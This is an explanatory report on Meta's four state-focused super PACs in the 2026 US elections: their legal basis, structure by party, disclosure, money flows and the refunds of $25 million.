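# Meta's four super PACs in the 2026 state elections and how their money was divided between the parties

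## Background: company money in state elections and why Meta entered them

Meta Platforms, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, pays for campaigning in US state elections through four super PACs, a type of political committee. Meta lists all four on its political engagement page: American Technology Excellence Project (ATEP), Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California), Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow. In 2025 the company put $65 million into the first two to back state politicians it considers friendly to artificial intelligence. The other two, one for Republicans and one for Democrats, became known in February 2026. By October of that year, Meta had taken back $25 million.

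A super PAC is a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Super PACs had existed for fifteen years when Meta started using them, and the cryptocurrency industry had already used them heavily. Meta's focus on state elections was less usual. Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, cites a tracker that found AI-focused committees had spent $55.5 million on federal races by August 2026. Another group cited there counted more than $20 million in AI money for state races, most of it from Meta and Google. Leading the Future, a $140 million network whose funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, focuses mostly on Congress.

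### What a company may pay for

Federal law bars a corporation from giving its own money to a candidate for Congress or the presidency. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees money in federal campaigns, explains in *Communications and other support by corporations and labor organizations* that a company may still pay for election messages to the general public, give to super PACs, and set up a PAC that collects donations from its staff and shareholders.

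The FEC's *Other filers* defines an independent expenditure as spending on a message that expressly calls for the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate and is not coordinated with the candidate, the campaign or a party. Such spending does not count as a contribution, so contribution limits do not apply to it. An advertisement that a company buys "at the request or suggestion of" a candidate is coordinated, and the FEC treats it as an in-kind contribution, which a company may not make to a federal candidate.

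Two court rulings in 2010 relied on this distinction to allow a new kind of committee. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations to make independent expenditures, and in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court let groups pool unlimited money for the same purpose. PBS reported that year on the first seven groups to form under the new rules. One columnist had begun to call these groups "super PACs". According to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, they may take any amount from individuals, corporations, unions and other committees, and must refuse money only from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations.

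Under the definition, the buyer can campaign on subjects other than the one it cares about. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, has collected more than 175 advertisements from AI-related super PACs, and Jenkins reports that most do not discuss AI.

Each state sets its own rules on gifts to candidates for state office. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *State Limits on Contributions to Candidates* (2025), 23 states forbid direct corporate gifts to candidates, 22 cap them and five (Alabama, Nebraska, Oregon, Utah and Virginia) set no limit. Texas forbids them. Illinois allows a corporation to give $14,600 per candidate, and California allows $5,900 per legislative candidate. Both limits apply separately to the primary and the general election, so a company could give a California legislative candidate $11,800 in total.

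Courts prohibit states from limiting independent spending, however, as New America notes. In Texas, for example, Meta may not give legislative candidates any money from its treasury, but The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on the state-level primaries there.

Strictly speaking, a super PAC is a federal election committee registered with the FEC. A chart by the Public Affairs Council, an association for corporate public affairs staff, notes that super PACs report to the FEC, "not the IRS, like 527s". Meta describes its committees as Section 527 organizations, after the section of the US tax code that exempts political organizations from tax, and their accounts are not filed with the FEC. News reports of ATEP's launch used both "nonfederal PAC" and "super PAC". The press still uses "super PAC", which describes accurately enough how the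 committees operate, since they can raise unlimited money and spend it independently of candidates.

### Where the money leaves a trail

A committee that works only on state races can have filings at both the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the campaign finance agencies of the states where it spends.

A committee's IRS filings start with Form 8871, the notice it uses to claim tax-exempt status. *Section 527 Political Organizations Revised Tax Filing Requirements* (2002), an IRS fact sheet now kept as a historical document, says the form is due within 24 hours of the committee's establishment and within 30 days of any material change. Until the committee files, its income, including donations, is taxable. The IRS's *Form 8871* exempts from filing committees that report to the FEC, candidates' own committees, state and local party committees, and groups that expect to stay below $25,000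 a year.

A committee reports its contributions and spending on Form 8872, which names everyone who has given it $200 or more in the calendar year and everyone to whom it has paid $500 or more. If it leaves something out, it owes tax on the missing amount at the top corporate rate. In an election year it can file monthly or quarterly. A quarterly filer can't report on January to March until April, which in 2026 was after the Texas primaries.

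Some committees may skip Form 8872 altogether. The IRS exempts what it calls qualified state and local political organizations, and the IRS definition of these has several conditions:

- The committee works solely on state or local offices.
- State law requires it to report its donors and payments to a state agency, with names and addresses at the same $200 and $500 thresholds, and it does so.
- Both the agency and the committee make those reports public.
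- No federal candidate or officeholder controls the committee, raises money for it or directs its spending.

The exemption spares a committee from reporting the same information twice. A missing IRS report is therefore not a sign of concealment, since the figures may be in a state database instead. If a donor works through several committees in several states, there may be no single office with a complete record of its giving. Forge the Future Project does file the IRS report, Form 8872. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*, an entry in its database of these filings, lists Meta Platforms as the committee's related organization.

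### What Meta gave before 2025

Meta had been a political donor for more than a decade, through channels restricted by law. In 2011 it formed a federal PAC, then called Facebook, Inc. PAC and now Meta PAC. Unlike a super PAC, a corporate PAC of this kind may give directly to federal candidates, but within strict limits. The company may pay only the PAC's running costs, so the money for candidates has to come from employees and other individuals. Meta says the PAC considers, among other factors, a candidate's alignment with the company's policy views and business interests, the size of Meta's presence in the state or district, and "political balance".

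Alongside the PAC, Meta gave corporate money directly to state candidates where state law allowed it, and it publishes a list of these gifts going back to 2013. Most of those states capped corporate gifts, which kept each one small. Meta says it does not make campaign contributions in the expectation of getting something back. Tiffany Muller, who runs the campaign finance reform group End Citizens United, told The Texas Tribune of AI-aligned super PACs in general that "they are expecting a return on that investment."

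Inaugurations were a third outlet for company money. In December 2024, Meta confirmed a $1 million gift to Donald Trump's second inauguration, a few weeks after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had met Trump privately at Mar-a-Lago, according to ABC News' *Meta donates $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund*. Meta had given nothing to Trump's first inauguration in 2017 or Joe Biden's in 2021, while Google had given $285,000 to each. Meta committed far more, $65 million, to state races in 2025.

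### Why the state capitols

Meta could lawfully have put the same money into federal super PACs, but it said it chose the states because of the volume of state legislation. When it launched ATEP in September 2025, it told CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology executives, that states had seen more than 1,100 "AI-related" bills that year. In Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*, published at the same time, company spokesperson Rachel Holland used the figure of 1,100 for "tech policy proposals", a broader category that could include bills on privacy or children's use of social media. Neither report lists the bills counted. The narrower reading has slightly better support because CIO Dive was working from a written statement, but it is safest to treat the figure as Meta's own count of bills on AI or closely related subjects. The count is of bills introduced, which far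 outnumber laws passed.

The ambiguity fits Meta's interests, which extend beyond AI. The company objects to a "patchwork" of differing state laws. Brian Rice, its vice president of public policy, used the word about AI regulation at the launch, and Meta also uses it about youth safety on its political engagement page. There, the company calls for legislation that would require app stores to verify ages and get parents' approval for downloads. Meta's physical operations also depend on state politics. It runs some of its AI computing from sites it owns in Texas, where The Texas Tribune reports a dispute among state and local officials over regulating data centers.

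In 2025 supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws tried to include it in the budget law that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but they did not find the votes. "Now the sphere of influence is the state house," Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive. According to Axios, technology lobbyists do well in Washington partly because Congress passes so little, and that advantage shrinks in state legislatures, where bills pass more easily. California's legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. New York enacted one, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. In August 2026 Jenkins described Trump as still pushing for a federal framework that would override state laws.

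The case for a single national rule is that differing state laws raise developers' costs and slow them down. A model or an app is the same product in every state, so a developer facing many different laws must either build to the strictest one or maintain several versions. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson for Leading the Future, argues that a national framework could protect people while fostering innovation, and that this is "very difficult" to do state by state. Meta also cites competition with China, saying that badly drafted state bills could slow American companies down.

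Defenders of state laws answer that the alternative to state rules is often no rules. The largest group on this side is Public First Action, led by two former members of Congress, one from each party. It supports state legislatures' work on AI and opposes federal efforts to freeze that work "without adequate federal safeguards". The AI company Anthropic has given the group $40 million, so this side has industry money too. Others doubt that the burden is as heavy as the companies suggest. Lucas Hansen, founder of the nonprofit CivAI, found the strength of the companies' opposition "a bit surprising" because the rules states had proposed were not stringent. He thought the companies were preparing for larger demands later.

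Both sides can accept a federal standard in principle. They disagree about what should apply until Congress writes one, and about how much protection it would have to contain before it could override state laws. The moratorium's failure helps the defenders of state laws on the first point, because there is no national framework to protect people in the meantime. The industry's argument on the second point would be stronger if it rested on an estimate of what it costs to comply with differing laws, rather than a count of bills introduced.

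Support for state regulation also crosses party lines. The RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, is a Democrat, while Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has championed an AI bill of rights, which did not pass in 2026. A company that hoped to slow such bills by electing friendlier legislators had reason to support candidates in both parties.

### What a state seat costs

State legislative campaigns are also cheap compared with congressional ones. Ballotpedia's *These are the results in the top five most expensive Texas State House elections* (2022) reports that incumbents in contested general elections for the Texas House that year raised an average of $401,248, and challengers $158,004. According to Issue One, a campaign finance reform group, a US House member defending a toss-up seat in 2024 raised about $10,900 a day. At that rate, matching the Texas incumbent's total would take 37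 days. Candidates in the 96 contested Texas House races of 2022 raised $51.2 million in total, less than Meta put into its first two committees.

Campaign costs have risen in the races that decide who controls a chamber, which averages don't show. Sam Chen, a Republican operative in Pennsylvania, told Spotlight PA (2024) that a state House race there might have cost tens of thousands of dollars a decade earlier. One candidate in 2024 had received more than $800,000 since May, and Spotlight PA traced the growth to out-of-state groups that channel national money into local elections.

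## Founding papers and company statements: what the four committees are

Meta announced the first two of its four committees, META California and ATEP, in August and September 2025, both open to candidates of either party. In November it added one for Democrats and one for Republicans, without announcing either.

### META California and ATEP

META California, the first of the four committees, dates from August 2025 and operates only in that state. Its full name is Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and the initials of the first four words spell "Meta". Two Meta policy executives, Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, led it. In a statement for The Verge's *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*, Rice said its purpose was to back "candidates regardless of party who recognize California's vital role in AI development".

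Meta launched ATEP on September 23, 2025, this time for the whole country and with outside managers. Axios identified them as Brian Baker, a longtime Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm. This pairing fits Meta's promise, in a statement to CIO Dive, to support candidates "regardless of party affiliation". Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland listed three aims for the committee: promoting and defending American technology companies, advocating for progress in AI, and putting parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. The third aim matches Meta's campaign to make app stores responsible for checking ages. Holland could not yet say which states ATEP would enter first or how many people it would employ.

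For several months these two committees were the only ones publicly known. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026), dated February 2, still described Meta's money as being in two super PACs, although the founding papers for two more were by then over ten weeks old.

### Making Our Tomorrow and Forge the Future Project

The committees' IRS reports, as listed by ProPublica, show that the first reporting period began on November 18, 2025 for Making Our Tomorrow, the Democratic committee, and two days later for Forge the Future Project, the Republican one. Meta probably set up the committees on or near those dates, because a new committee has only 24 hours to notify the IRS. Neither took in or spent any money before the end of the year.

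The New York Times revealed both committees on February 18, 2026, three months after the first of those dates. ProPublica lists Meta Platforms as the related organization of both committees and marks their leadership details as last updated in 2025. If Meta's name was in the original notices, anyone who searched the IRS database for it could have found the committees before the Times did. Making Our Tomorrow had also registered in Illinois a week before the story, filing a statement of organization dated February 11, according to Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow*, a page that compiles the state's campaign finance records.

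Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow described their purpose to the IRS in identical words, as supporting or opposing the election of state and local candidates. Neither description mentions a political party or AI. Khaki Brownlow is treasurer of Forge the Future Project, and Nhi Pham is treasurer of Making Our Tomorrow. Illinois also requires every political committee to name a chair. Making Our Tomorrow, the Democratic committee, named Brian Rice, the Meta vice president who leads META California.

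Baker, speaking for Forge the Future Project, described it as a committee for electing Republicans, and Peter Kauffman, speaking for Making Our Tomorrow, said its task was to elect Democrats. ATEP's promise to ignore party affiliation can still hold for the operation as a whole, but neither of these two committees could make it. The promise also doesn't settle how much each party gets, because a company could back candidates "regardless of party" and still spend most of its money on one side.

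| Committee | Earliest date | People named | Party | Territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| META California | August 2025 (announced) | Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, leaders | Both | California |
| ATEP | September 23, 2025 (announced) | Brian Baker and Hilltop Public Solutions, managers | Both | Any state |
| Making Our Tomorrow | November 18, 2025 (first IRS period) | Brian Rice, chair in Illinois; Nhi Pham, treasurer; Peter Kauffman, speaking for it | Democrats | Illinois first |
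| Forge the Future Project | November 20, 2025 (first IRS period) | Khaki Brownlow, treasurer; Brian Baker, speaking for it | Republicans | Texas first |

ATEP is usually described as the umbrella over the two party arms. A Houston Chronicle article, reposted in The Weaker Party's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026), says Meta invested $45 million in Forge the Future Project, which is the sum Meta gave ATEP. Baker's role in both committees supports this description. The registration papers support it less well, because the IRS entries list Meta, not ATEP, as the related organization of each arm. Meta Platforms is also Making Our Tomorrow's only donor in Illinois, and Forge the Future Project reported that its February money in Texas came from Meta. On paper, the arms look more like separate Meta committees alongside ATEP than subsidiaries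 of it, so it is safer to use "umbrella" to describe who manages the work than who owns the committees.

Meta gave ATEP and META California a combined $65 million. Particle News' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads* reports that Meta gave $45 million to ATEP, but mistakenly treats the $65 million as a further sum given to "new partisan PACs". In the summer of 2026, Meta took back some of its money from ATEP and META California, in what a spokesperson called "adjustments", according to Anastasakos (2026) in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*.

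### What a one-party committee allows

ATEP could have bought advertisements for both Democrats and Republicans itself, just as META California works for both parties under one name. The reasons for splitting the work are practical and are strongest in primaries.

One explanation for the separate party arms is staffing. American campaign consultants mostly work for one party, and a firm that wants more Democratic clients has reason not to take Republican work. Making Our Tomorrow's spending in Illinois fits this pattern. All 39 payments it recorded there between February 18 and March 9, 2026, went to one company, Progressive Campaign Solutions LLC. ATEP's leadership had combined a Republican strategist and a Democratic firm, but the arms let each side hire its own people and keep its own accounts.

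The messages also differ. In a primary the audience is mostly one party's loyal voters, and what pleases them may offend the other party's. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat and opens with two advertisements that could hardly have run under the same name. One praised a Democratic congressional candidate in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. The other, in Texas, recommended a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The Utah advertisement came from another AI network's Democratic arm, not Meta's, but the method is the same. Forge the Future Project's first Texas advertisement for a statewide candidate was about keeping taxes low, according to the Chronicle article, and did not mention AI or data centers.

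Giving each party's committee its own name also keeps Democratic and Republican candidates off the same list. If a single committee had paid for both sets of advertisements, any opponent could have told Democratic voters that the candidate's backers were electing Republicans in Texas. With two committees, that argument takes longer to make and is weaker, but opponents can still use it. In Illinois, the campaign of Demi Palecek, a Democratic candidate for the state House, attacked her primary rival Adam Braun over support from Making Our Tomorrow, Meta's Democratic committee, which had a Democratic consultant. The Chicagoland Journal's *Palecek Campaign Targets Braun Over Support from “MAGA billionaire” Zuckerberg* reports that her press release linked that support to Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

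Meta has less to gain from separate party committees in California. The state's primaries for state office put candidates of all parties on one ballot, and the top two advance to the general election, whatever their party. A committee there therefore has to address voters of all parties from the start. This may be why META California has no Republican or Democratic offshoot, although Meta's wish to have its own executives in charge in its home state could explain it just as well.

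*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and its Anthropic-backed opponent, Public First, each run one arm per party, a design Meta uses but did not invent. Leading the Future has Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Public First has Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. The split lets a single-issue donor work in a country with two parties and separate primaries. It can't be a mark of one side's politics, since the two networks disagree about regulation.

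Leading the Future's committees report to the FEC, where one search covers the whole country, while records for Meta's committees are spread across several places. But Meta's committees have only one sponsor, whereas Leading the Future draws on several companies and wealthy individuals, and a reader of its filings has to work out which of them matter.

### The report that the arms target Congress

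Making Our Tomorrow and Forge the Future Project both told the IRS that they exist to support or oppose state and local candidates, and their spending matches that purpose. IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*, a review of outside groups in the Illinois primary, puts Making Our Tomorrow in four state legislative races. In Texas, Forge the Future Project backed candidates for the state Senate and other state-level offices. Common Dreams (2026) was therefore wrong when it wrote, soon after the Times story, that the two committees would work to influence congressional races in those states.

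The mistake is understandable because Think Big was spending in Illinois congressional primaries in the same weeks, with $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr. and $1.1 million for Melissa Bean, according to IPM Newsroom. Common Dreams also quoted two congressional candidates on the news about Meta. Leading the Future, not any Meta committee, was attacking one of them, Alex Bores of New York.

The error misstates what the money was for. Meta set up these committees to influence votes on state bills, not on a federal law that would override those bills.

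### Where Meta's name appears

How easily a voter can connect a committee to Meta depends on the state. California has the plainest rule, which requires a sponsored committee to carry its sponsor's name. Meta therefore could not have run its California campaign under a name like Making Our Tomorrow without adding its own. The California committee includes Meta's name as an acronym, which also works somewhat like branding.

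Texas Scorecard's *Meta-Backed PAC Pumps Over $1.2 Million Into Texas Republican Primaries* gives the Republican arm's name in Texas as "Forge the Future Project with Meta". The name it uses with the IRS is shorter and doesn't mention Meta. The committee's Texas papers also list Meta as its "controlling entity", a stronger term than the IRS's "related organization", which indicates a link but not who is in charge.

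Illinois falls between the two. *10 ILCS 5/9-2*, a section of the state's election code, requires a political action committee's name to include the name of whoever formed it, and limits each person or company to one such committee. Making Our Tomorrow registered as an independent expenditure committee, a type that can spend without limit and is exempt from both rules. Meta therefore did not have to include "Meta" in the name, as it would have for an ordinary Illinois PAC, whether or not that was its aim.

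The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 26* requires every political committee to give the full name and address of any sponsoring entity on its statement of organization. A committee that has not named a sponsor must amend the statement if one donor supplies 33% of its total funding in a quarter. Meta supplied all of Making Our Tomorrow's money in Illinois. Its contribution arrived on February 12, the day after the committee filed its statement, and the committee filed a second statement on February 23. That filing may be the required amendment, though a committee can have other reasons to refile.

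Illinois also made the information available before the vote. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that works for stricter campaign finance rules, explains in its comments on an Illinois bill that a group that raises and spends money on the state's elections must register with the state's board of elections and file public reports. Making Our Tomorrow filed nine short-notice reports for the first quarter, one for the money it received and eight for its spending. Palecek's press release shows that at least one rival campaign knew who was behind the committee before the vote.

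### Neutral names and one man's control

Critics of the AI industry's committees often start with the names. News Times' *I got crushed* (2026) calls the names Jobs and Democracy PAC and American Mission "nondescript" and describes the text of their advertisements as so generic that a machine might have written it. The New Republic's *In Illinois, a Deluge of Corporate PAC Ads Sold Populism. Wait, What?* calls Think Big "innocuous-sounding." Both articles are about other networks, but the objection applies equally to Making Our Tomorrow and Forge the Future Project. Someone who receives a leaflet from either committee can't tell from the name that a technology company is involved, and a leaflet about taxes gives no further clue.

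Meta has disclosed its link to the committees in the IRS papers of both arms, in the donor reports in Texas and Illinois, and on its own political engagement page. That is a good answer to the charge of secret money. Many political groups take money from nonprofits that don't name their donors, and H.B. 5154, an Illinois bill that Campaign Legal Center supports, would make big spenders reveal the original source of their money. The bill would change little for Making Our Tomorrow, whose listed donor is already the original source. But disclosure in a database does not answer the complaint about names, because that complaint is about voters who will never look at one. A state can deal with it directly, as California has shown.

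Meta was also slow to update its own page. On May 1, 2026, more than ten weeks after the Times story and after the March primaries in Texas and Illinois, the US edition still described only two "newly formed" organizations through which Meta "plans to support" state candidates, META California and ATEP. By August 24 the UK edition listed four, including both party arms. The August page also linked to a report of 2026 corporate contributions, which the May page did not. Because these are different national editions, Meta may have updated one before the other. The delay was more likely due to neglect than concealment, because the May page was also missing Meta's first-quarter federal lobbying report, due on April 20. Still, a voter who checked the page at any point during the primary campaigns in Texas and Illinois, where the party arms began, would probably not have found either arm.

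Critics also object to Zuckerberg's control over the money. Rick Hasen, a professor of election law at UCLA, told The Verge that the California committee was a way for Zuckerberg to "spend the company's money on his political choices". He added that Google has no single majority shareholder who can dictate what the company does, and that Zuckerberg could have used his own fortune. Datamation's *Meta Launches AI Super PAC to Fight Regulation Laws* (2025) likewise called ATEP, in effect, a personal political war chest. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes because his shares carry extra votes, although he does not own most of the company.

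On the same engagement page, Meta denies that the personal political preferences of its executives, directors or employees influence the company's contributions. Its head of global policy oversees all corporate political activity, and a board committee of independent directors oversees the policy on political contributions. These arrangements put other people between Zuckerberg and a given payment, but they can't settle Hasen's point, because shareholders elect the directors and Zuckerberg has most of the votes. Hasen's argument, however, is about what Zuckerberg is able to do and does not show that he picked the candidates. A structure with an arm for each party looks more like a plan to protect a business than an expression of Zuckerberg's party loyalties. Still, his personal interests are hard to separate from Meta's, since what is good for its AI business is also good for him.

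Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats support for both parties as part of the problem. It argues that the industry drowns out voters who are worried about AI by giving to any candidate willing to champion its cause, whatever the party. It calls for stronger transparency rules, better enforcement of the requirement that outside spending be independent of candidates, and overturning the legal framework that lets companies spend without limit. Only the last of these changes would have stopped Meta's plan. The company could meet a stricter disclosure rule by putting its name on everything, as it already does in California.

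## The accounts: where the $65 million came from, went and returned

Meta gave META California $20 million in August 2025 and ATEP $45 million the following month. Those two payments make up the $65 million, and Meta made both before either party arm received any money.

The New York Times story of February 18 therefore revealed two new super PACs funded by Meta, not another $65 million. Some later coverage was unclear about this. Common Dreams wrote in one sentence that Meta planned to spend $65 million on the midterms and had one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, which suggests that those two received the whole sum. Added together, the figures in Particle News come to $110 million, which is $45 million too much because the $65 million already includes what Meta gave ATEP.

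### How transfers inflate a total

The same mistake can happen, less obviously, with any network that has a central committee and party arms. Leading the Future's transfers, for example, are on file with the FEC. Koltai found that its central committee had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to its Democratic arm, Think Big, and $20 million to its Republican arm, American Mission. When Think Big uses that money to buy an advertisement, the same dollars appear in the records again as Think Big's spending. Anyone who adds the central committee's $52 million to the arms' spending could count as much as $40 million twice.

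The remedy is to count money only when it enters the network from a donor and when it leaves to pay for something. Transfers within the network cancel out, though they can make up most of a committee's payments. Public First PAC, on the other side of the argument over regulation, had paid out $4.4 million, all but about $100,000 of it to its own network's two party arms.

Meta's two arms received a combined $5.5 million in the first quarter of 2026. Whether that money adds to the $65 million depends on who is named as the payer. If Meta paid the arms itself, the total is $70.5 million. If ATEP paid them, the money is part of the $45 million Meta gave ATEP in 2025, and adding it to the $65 million would count it twice.

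### The party arms' first quarter

According to ProPublica, Forge the Future Project took in $2.75 million between January 1 and March 31 and spent $1.36 million, while Making Our Tomorrow took in the same amount but spent only $694,332. At the end of March, Forge the Future Project therefore had about $1.39 million left and Making Our Tomorrow about $2.06 million. The Texas and Illinois primaries were over by then, and the two PACs together had spent 37% of their money.

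Texas accounts for most of what Forge the Future Project spent. Citing the committee's state filings, Waltens lists sums for twelve candidates in Texas Scorecard that add up to about $1.23 million. The other $130,000 or so in the IRS total could be overheads, Texas bills from outside the state report's period, or work in another state.

The Illinois figures are harder to reconcile. *Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races* (2026), from the Illinois politics news site Capitol Fax, put Making Our Tomorrow's spending at $561,000 on March 16, the day before the primary. After the vote, IPM Newsroom put it at about $750,000. The committee itself reported $694,332 to the IRS.

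Timing explains part of the difference. The online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) lists another $66,000 on March 16 itself, and Illinois Election Data, which lists filings with the state, shows a report from the committee for $13,798.77 on March 31. If Capitol Fax made its count before both, adding them brings the total to about $641,000. Costs that do not count as candidate spending, such as legal and accounting fees, could make up the remaining $50,000 or so.

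IPM Newsroom's higher figure may be the amount the committee had available in Illinois, not the amount it spent. *Meta Pours $750K into Illinois Primaries Ahead of Social Media Tax Vote*, a brief item for investors, reports that Meta started the committee with exactly that amount, $750,000, though the item is a weak source. The IRS figure is the best of the three for total spending because it comes from the committee and covers a full quarter.

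ProPublica's totals for both arms stop at March 31. A committee that files quarterly must report to the IRS in July for April to June, in October for July to September, and again within 30 days of the general election. Those reports would cover the whole general election campaign. The first-quarter figures are therefore a minimum for what the arms received and spent in 2026, and the balances are as of the end of March.

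### Who paid the party arms

The New York Times expected ATEP to fund the arms when it revealed them in February. That would fit ATEP's role as the umbrella committee and keep all of Meta's giving within the $65 million.

State records point to Meta instead. Waltens reports that Forge the Future Project received $1.365 million from Meta in February alone. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* also names Meta as the donor, in an entry dated February 23, but this tracker uses the same Texas filings, so it doesn't independently confirm Waltens's report. Illinois records are separate evidence, since they list Meta Platforms as Making Our Tomorrow's only donor. Including the $750,000 for Illinois, payments under Meta's own name total about $2.1 million of the $5.5 million.

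Meta more likely paid the $2.1 million directly than through ATEP. A donor report normally names whoever made the payment, and two committees with different treasurers both named Meta in different states. The reports could still be consistent with the Times's account, because a committee might list Meta as the donor if the money was originally Meta's, even if it had passed through ATEP. Forge the Future Project's Texas papers do name Meta as its controlling entity.

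The remaining $3.4 million is less certain. Forge the Future Project spent $1.36 million in the quarter, almost the same as the $1.365 million it received from Meta, and Making Our Tomorrow spent a little less than its $750,000. Meta appears to have given each arm roughly what its first state campaign would cost. The rest looks like a reserve for later campaigns, and either Meta or ATEP could have provided it.

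Two documents can show whether an arm's money came directly from Meta or from ATEP. The itemized part of each arm's first-quarter IRS report lists its donors. Meta's published list of corporate contributions, which also covers gifts to Section 527 organizations, should include any payment from Meta to an arm but not transfers from ATEP.

If the donor named in the state filings is correct, Meta had given the four committees between $67.1 million and $70.5 million by the end of March 2026. If all the money passed through ATEP, the total is still $65 million. That remains the standard figure for all four committees, and Anastasakos uses it when relaying a later New York Times report. Based on the first-quarter accounts, it is too low by at most 8%.

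### The refunds

The later Times report, published on October 16, 2026, described refunds to Meta. According to Anastasakos, ATEP refunded Meta $22 million in two payments in July and August, and META California refunded $3 million in August. That leaves net funding of $40 million, not counting anything Meta paid the party arms directly.

Anastasakos calls the $65 million a pledge, but Meta had paid it in full before taking part of it back, since a committee can refund only money it has received. By contrast, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly canceled a planned gift to Leading the Future, also of $25 million, before the committee received it.

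ATEP returned 49% of what Meta had given it, and META California returned 15%. Before the refunds, ATEP had received more than twice as much as META California. Afterward, Meta's net contributions were $23 million to ATEP and $17 million to META California. Meta therefore cut its funding mainly outside California, its home state.

To cover the refunds, ATEP must still have held at least $22 million when it made the first one in July, unless it had other income. So it can't have spent or transferred more than $23 million in the nine months or so since its launch.

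A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and declined to tell the Times more about why they happened. The word could mean either a smaller budget or a transfer between accounts. Meta probably paid the party arms directly in February, so it could have taken money out of ATEP in the summer and given some of it to Forge the Future Project or Making Our Tomorrow for the fall. In that case, its net withdrawal was less than $25 million. There is no evidence that this happened, but the arms' third-quarter reports should show any such payments.

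### Why Meta may have pulled back

Since Meta has given no reason, every explanation is conjecture, and the evidence for each varies a good deal.

The most popular explanation is public hostility to AI. Sledge (2026) analyzed federal election records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores of New York. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

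The timing is consistent with a backlash, since New York held its primary on June 23 and ATEP made its first refund the following month. But Sledge's figures cover the two federal networks, not Meta's committees. Those networks mostly moved to safer seats or held their money, while Meta's committees refunded money they could have kept for later. Hostility to data centers also gives Meta a reason to spend more, because it has something to lose in a state that is considering a moratorium. Backlash explains the refunds only if Meta thought its support had become a burden to the candidates it backed. Demi Palecek's press release attacking her rival in Illinois suggests that opponents saw it that way, but one press release is thin evidence of why Meta made a $25 million decision.

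Poor results may also have made Meta doubt the Democratic side of its plan. In Illinois, only one of Making Our Tomorrow's four candidates won, which IPM Newsroom called "a dismal showing". The Illinois results do less to explain a refund from META California, because that committee has its own managers and California has a different kind of primary.

The accounts best support a more ordinary explanation, that Meta had put in more than the work required. The arms' first campaigns, in two large states, cost about $2.05 million together. ATEP's $45 million would have paid for more than twenty such rounds. One would expect a surplus like July's, of at least $22 million, if Meta had funded the committee before knowing which races it would enter. At the launch, Meta's spokesperson could not yet name ATEP's first states.

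A surplus doesn't explain why Meta took the money back just before the general election campaign, when a political committee usually has the most use for it. Meta could have waited until November to see what was left, or kept the balance for the next cycle. It probably had another reason not to look for more races to enter, and caution about public opinion is a reasonable guess.

The last possibility is that Meta expected more from the federal government and so needed less from the states. A federal law that overrode state rules would make friendly state legislators less valuable to the company. In September, Mark Zuckerberg joined other technology executives in signing Donald Trump's "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which Anastasakos describes as a voluntary pact that sets out safeguards and leaves companies to police themselves. Meta also gave $5 million toward Trump's White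 House ballroom. But the accord came after the refunds, and because it is voluntary, it does not override state rules.

Meta was not short of cash. It says on its political engagement page that it is investing "hundreds of billions of dollars" in AI, and $25 million is tiny by comparison.

### Spending in other states

ATEP could work in any state, and Anastasakos writes that Meta's committees were active in the primaries "particularly in states weighing data center moratoriums or AI legislation". This suggests a campaign that went beyond Texas, Illinois and California. The only example that follows, though, is from California, where META California spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor.

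*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* credits Meta's committees with $1.9 million in spending through June 22, names only Texas and Illinois, and calls ATEP and META California "dormant". The tracker can't establish that they were dormant, because it uses filings from the FEC, Texas and Illinois and would miss anything META California reported in California or ATEP reported in the other 47 states. Its makers call their figures "a floor, not a ceiling", and the total is low even for the party arms, which had already reported about $2.05 million to the IRS by the end of March.

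Neither source gives a candidate or an amount for a fourth state. ATEP may have spent anywhere from very little to $23 million outside Texas and Illinois. The upper limit is based on the refunds, and it would be lower if ATEP passed any money to the party arms. Filings with the campaign finance agencies of whichever states it entered could narrow the range.

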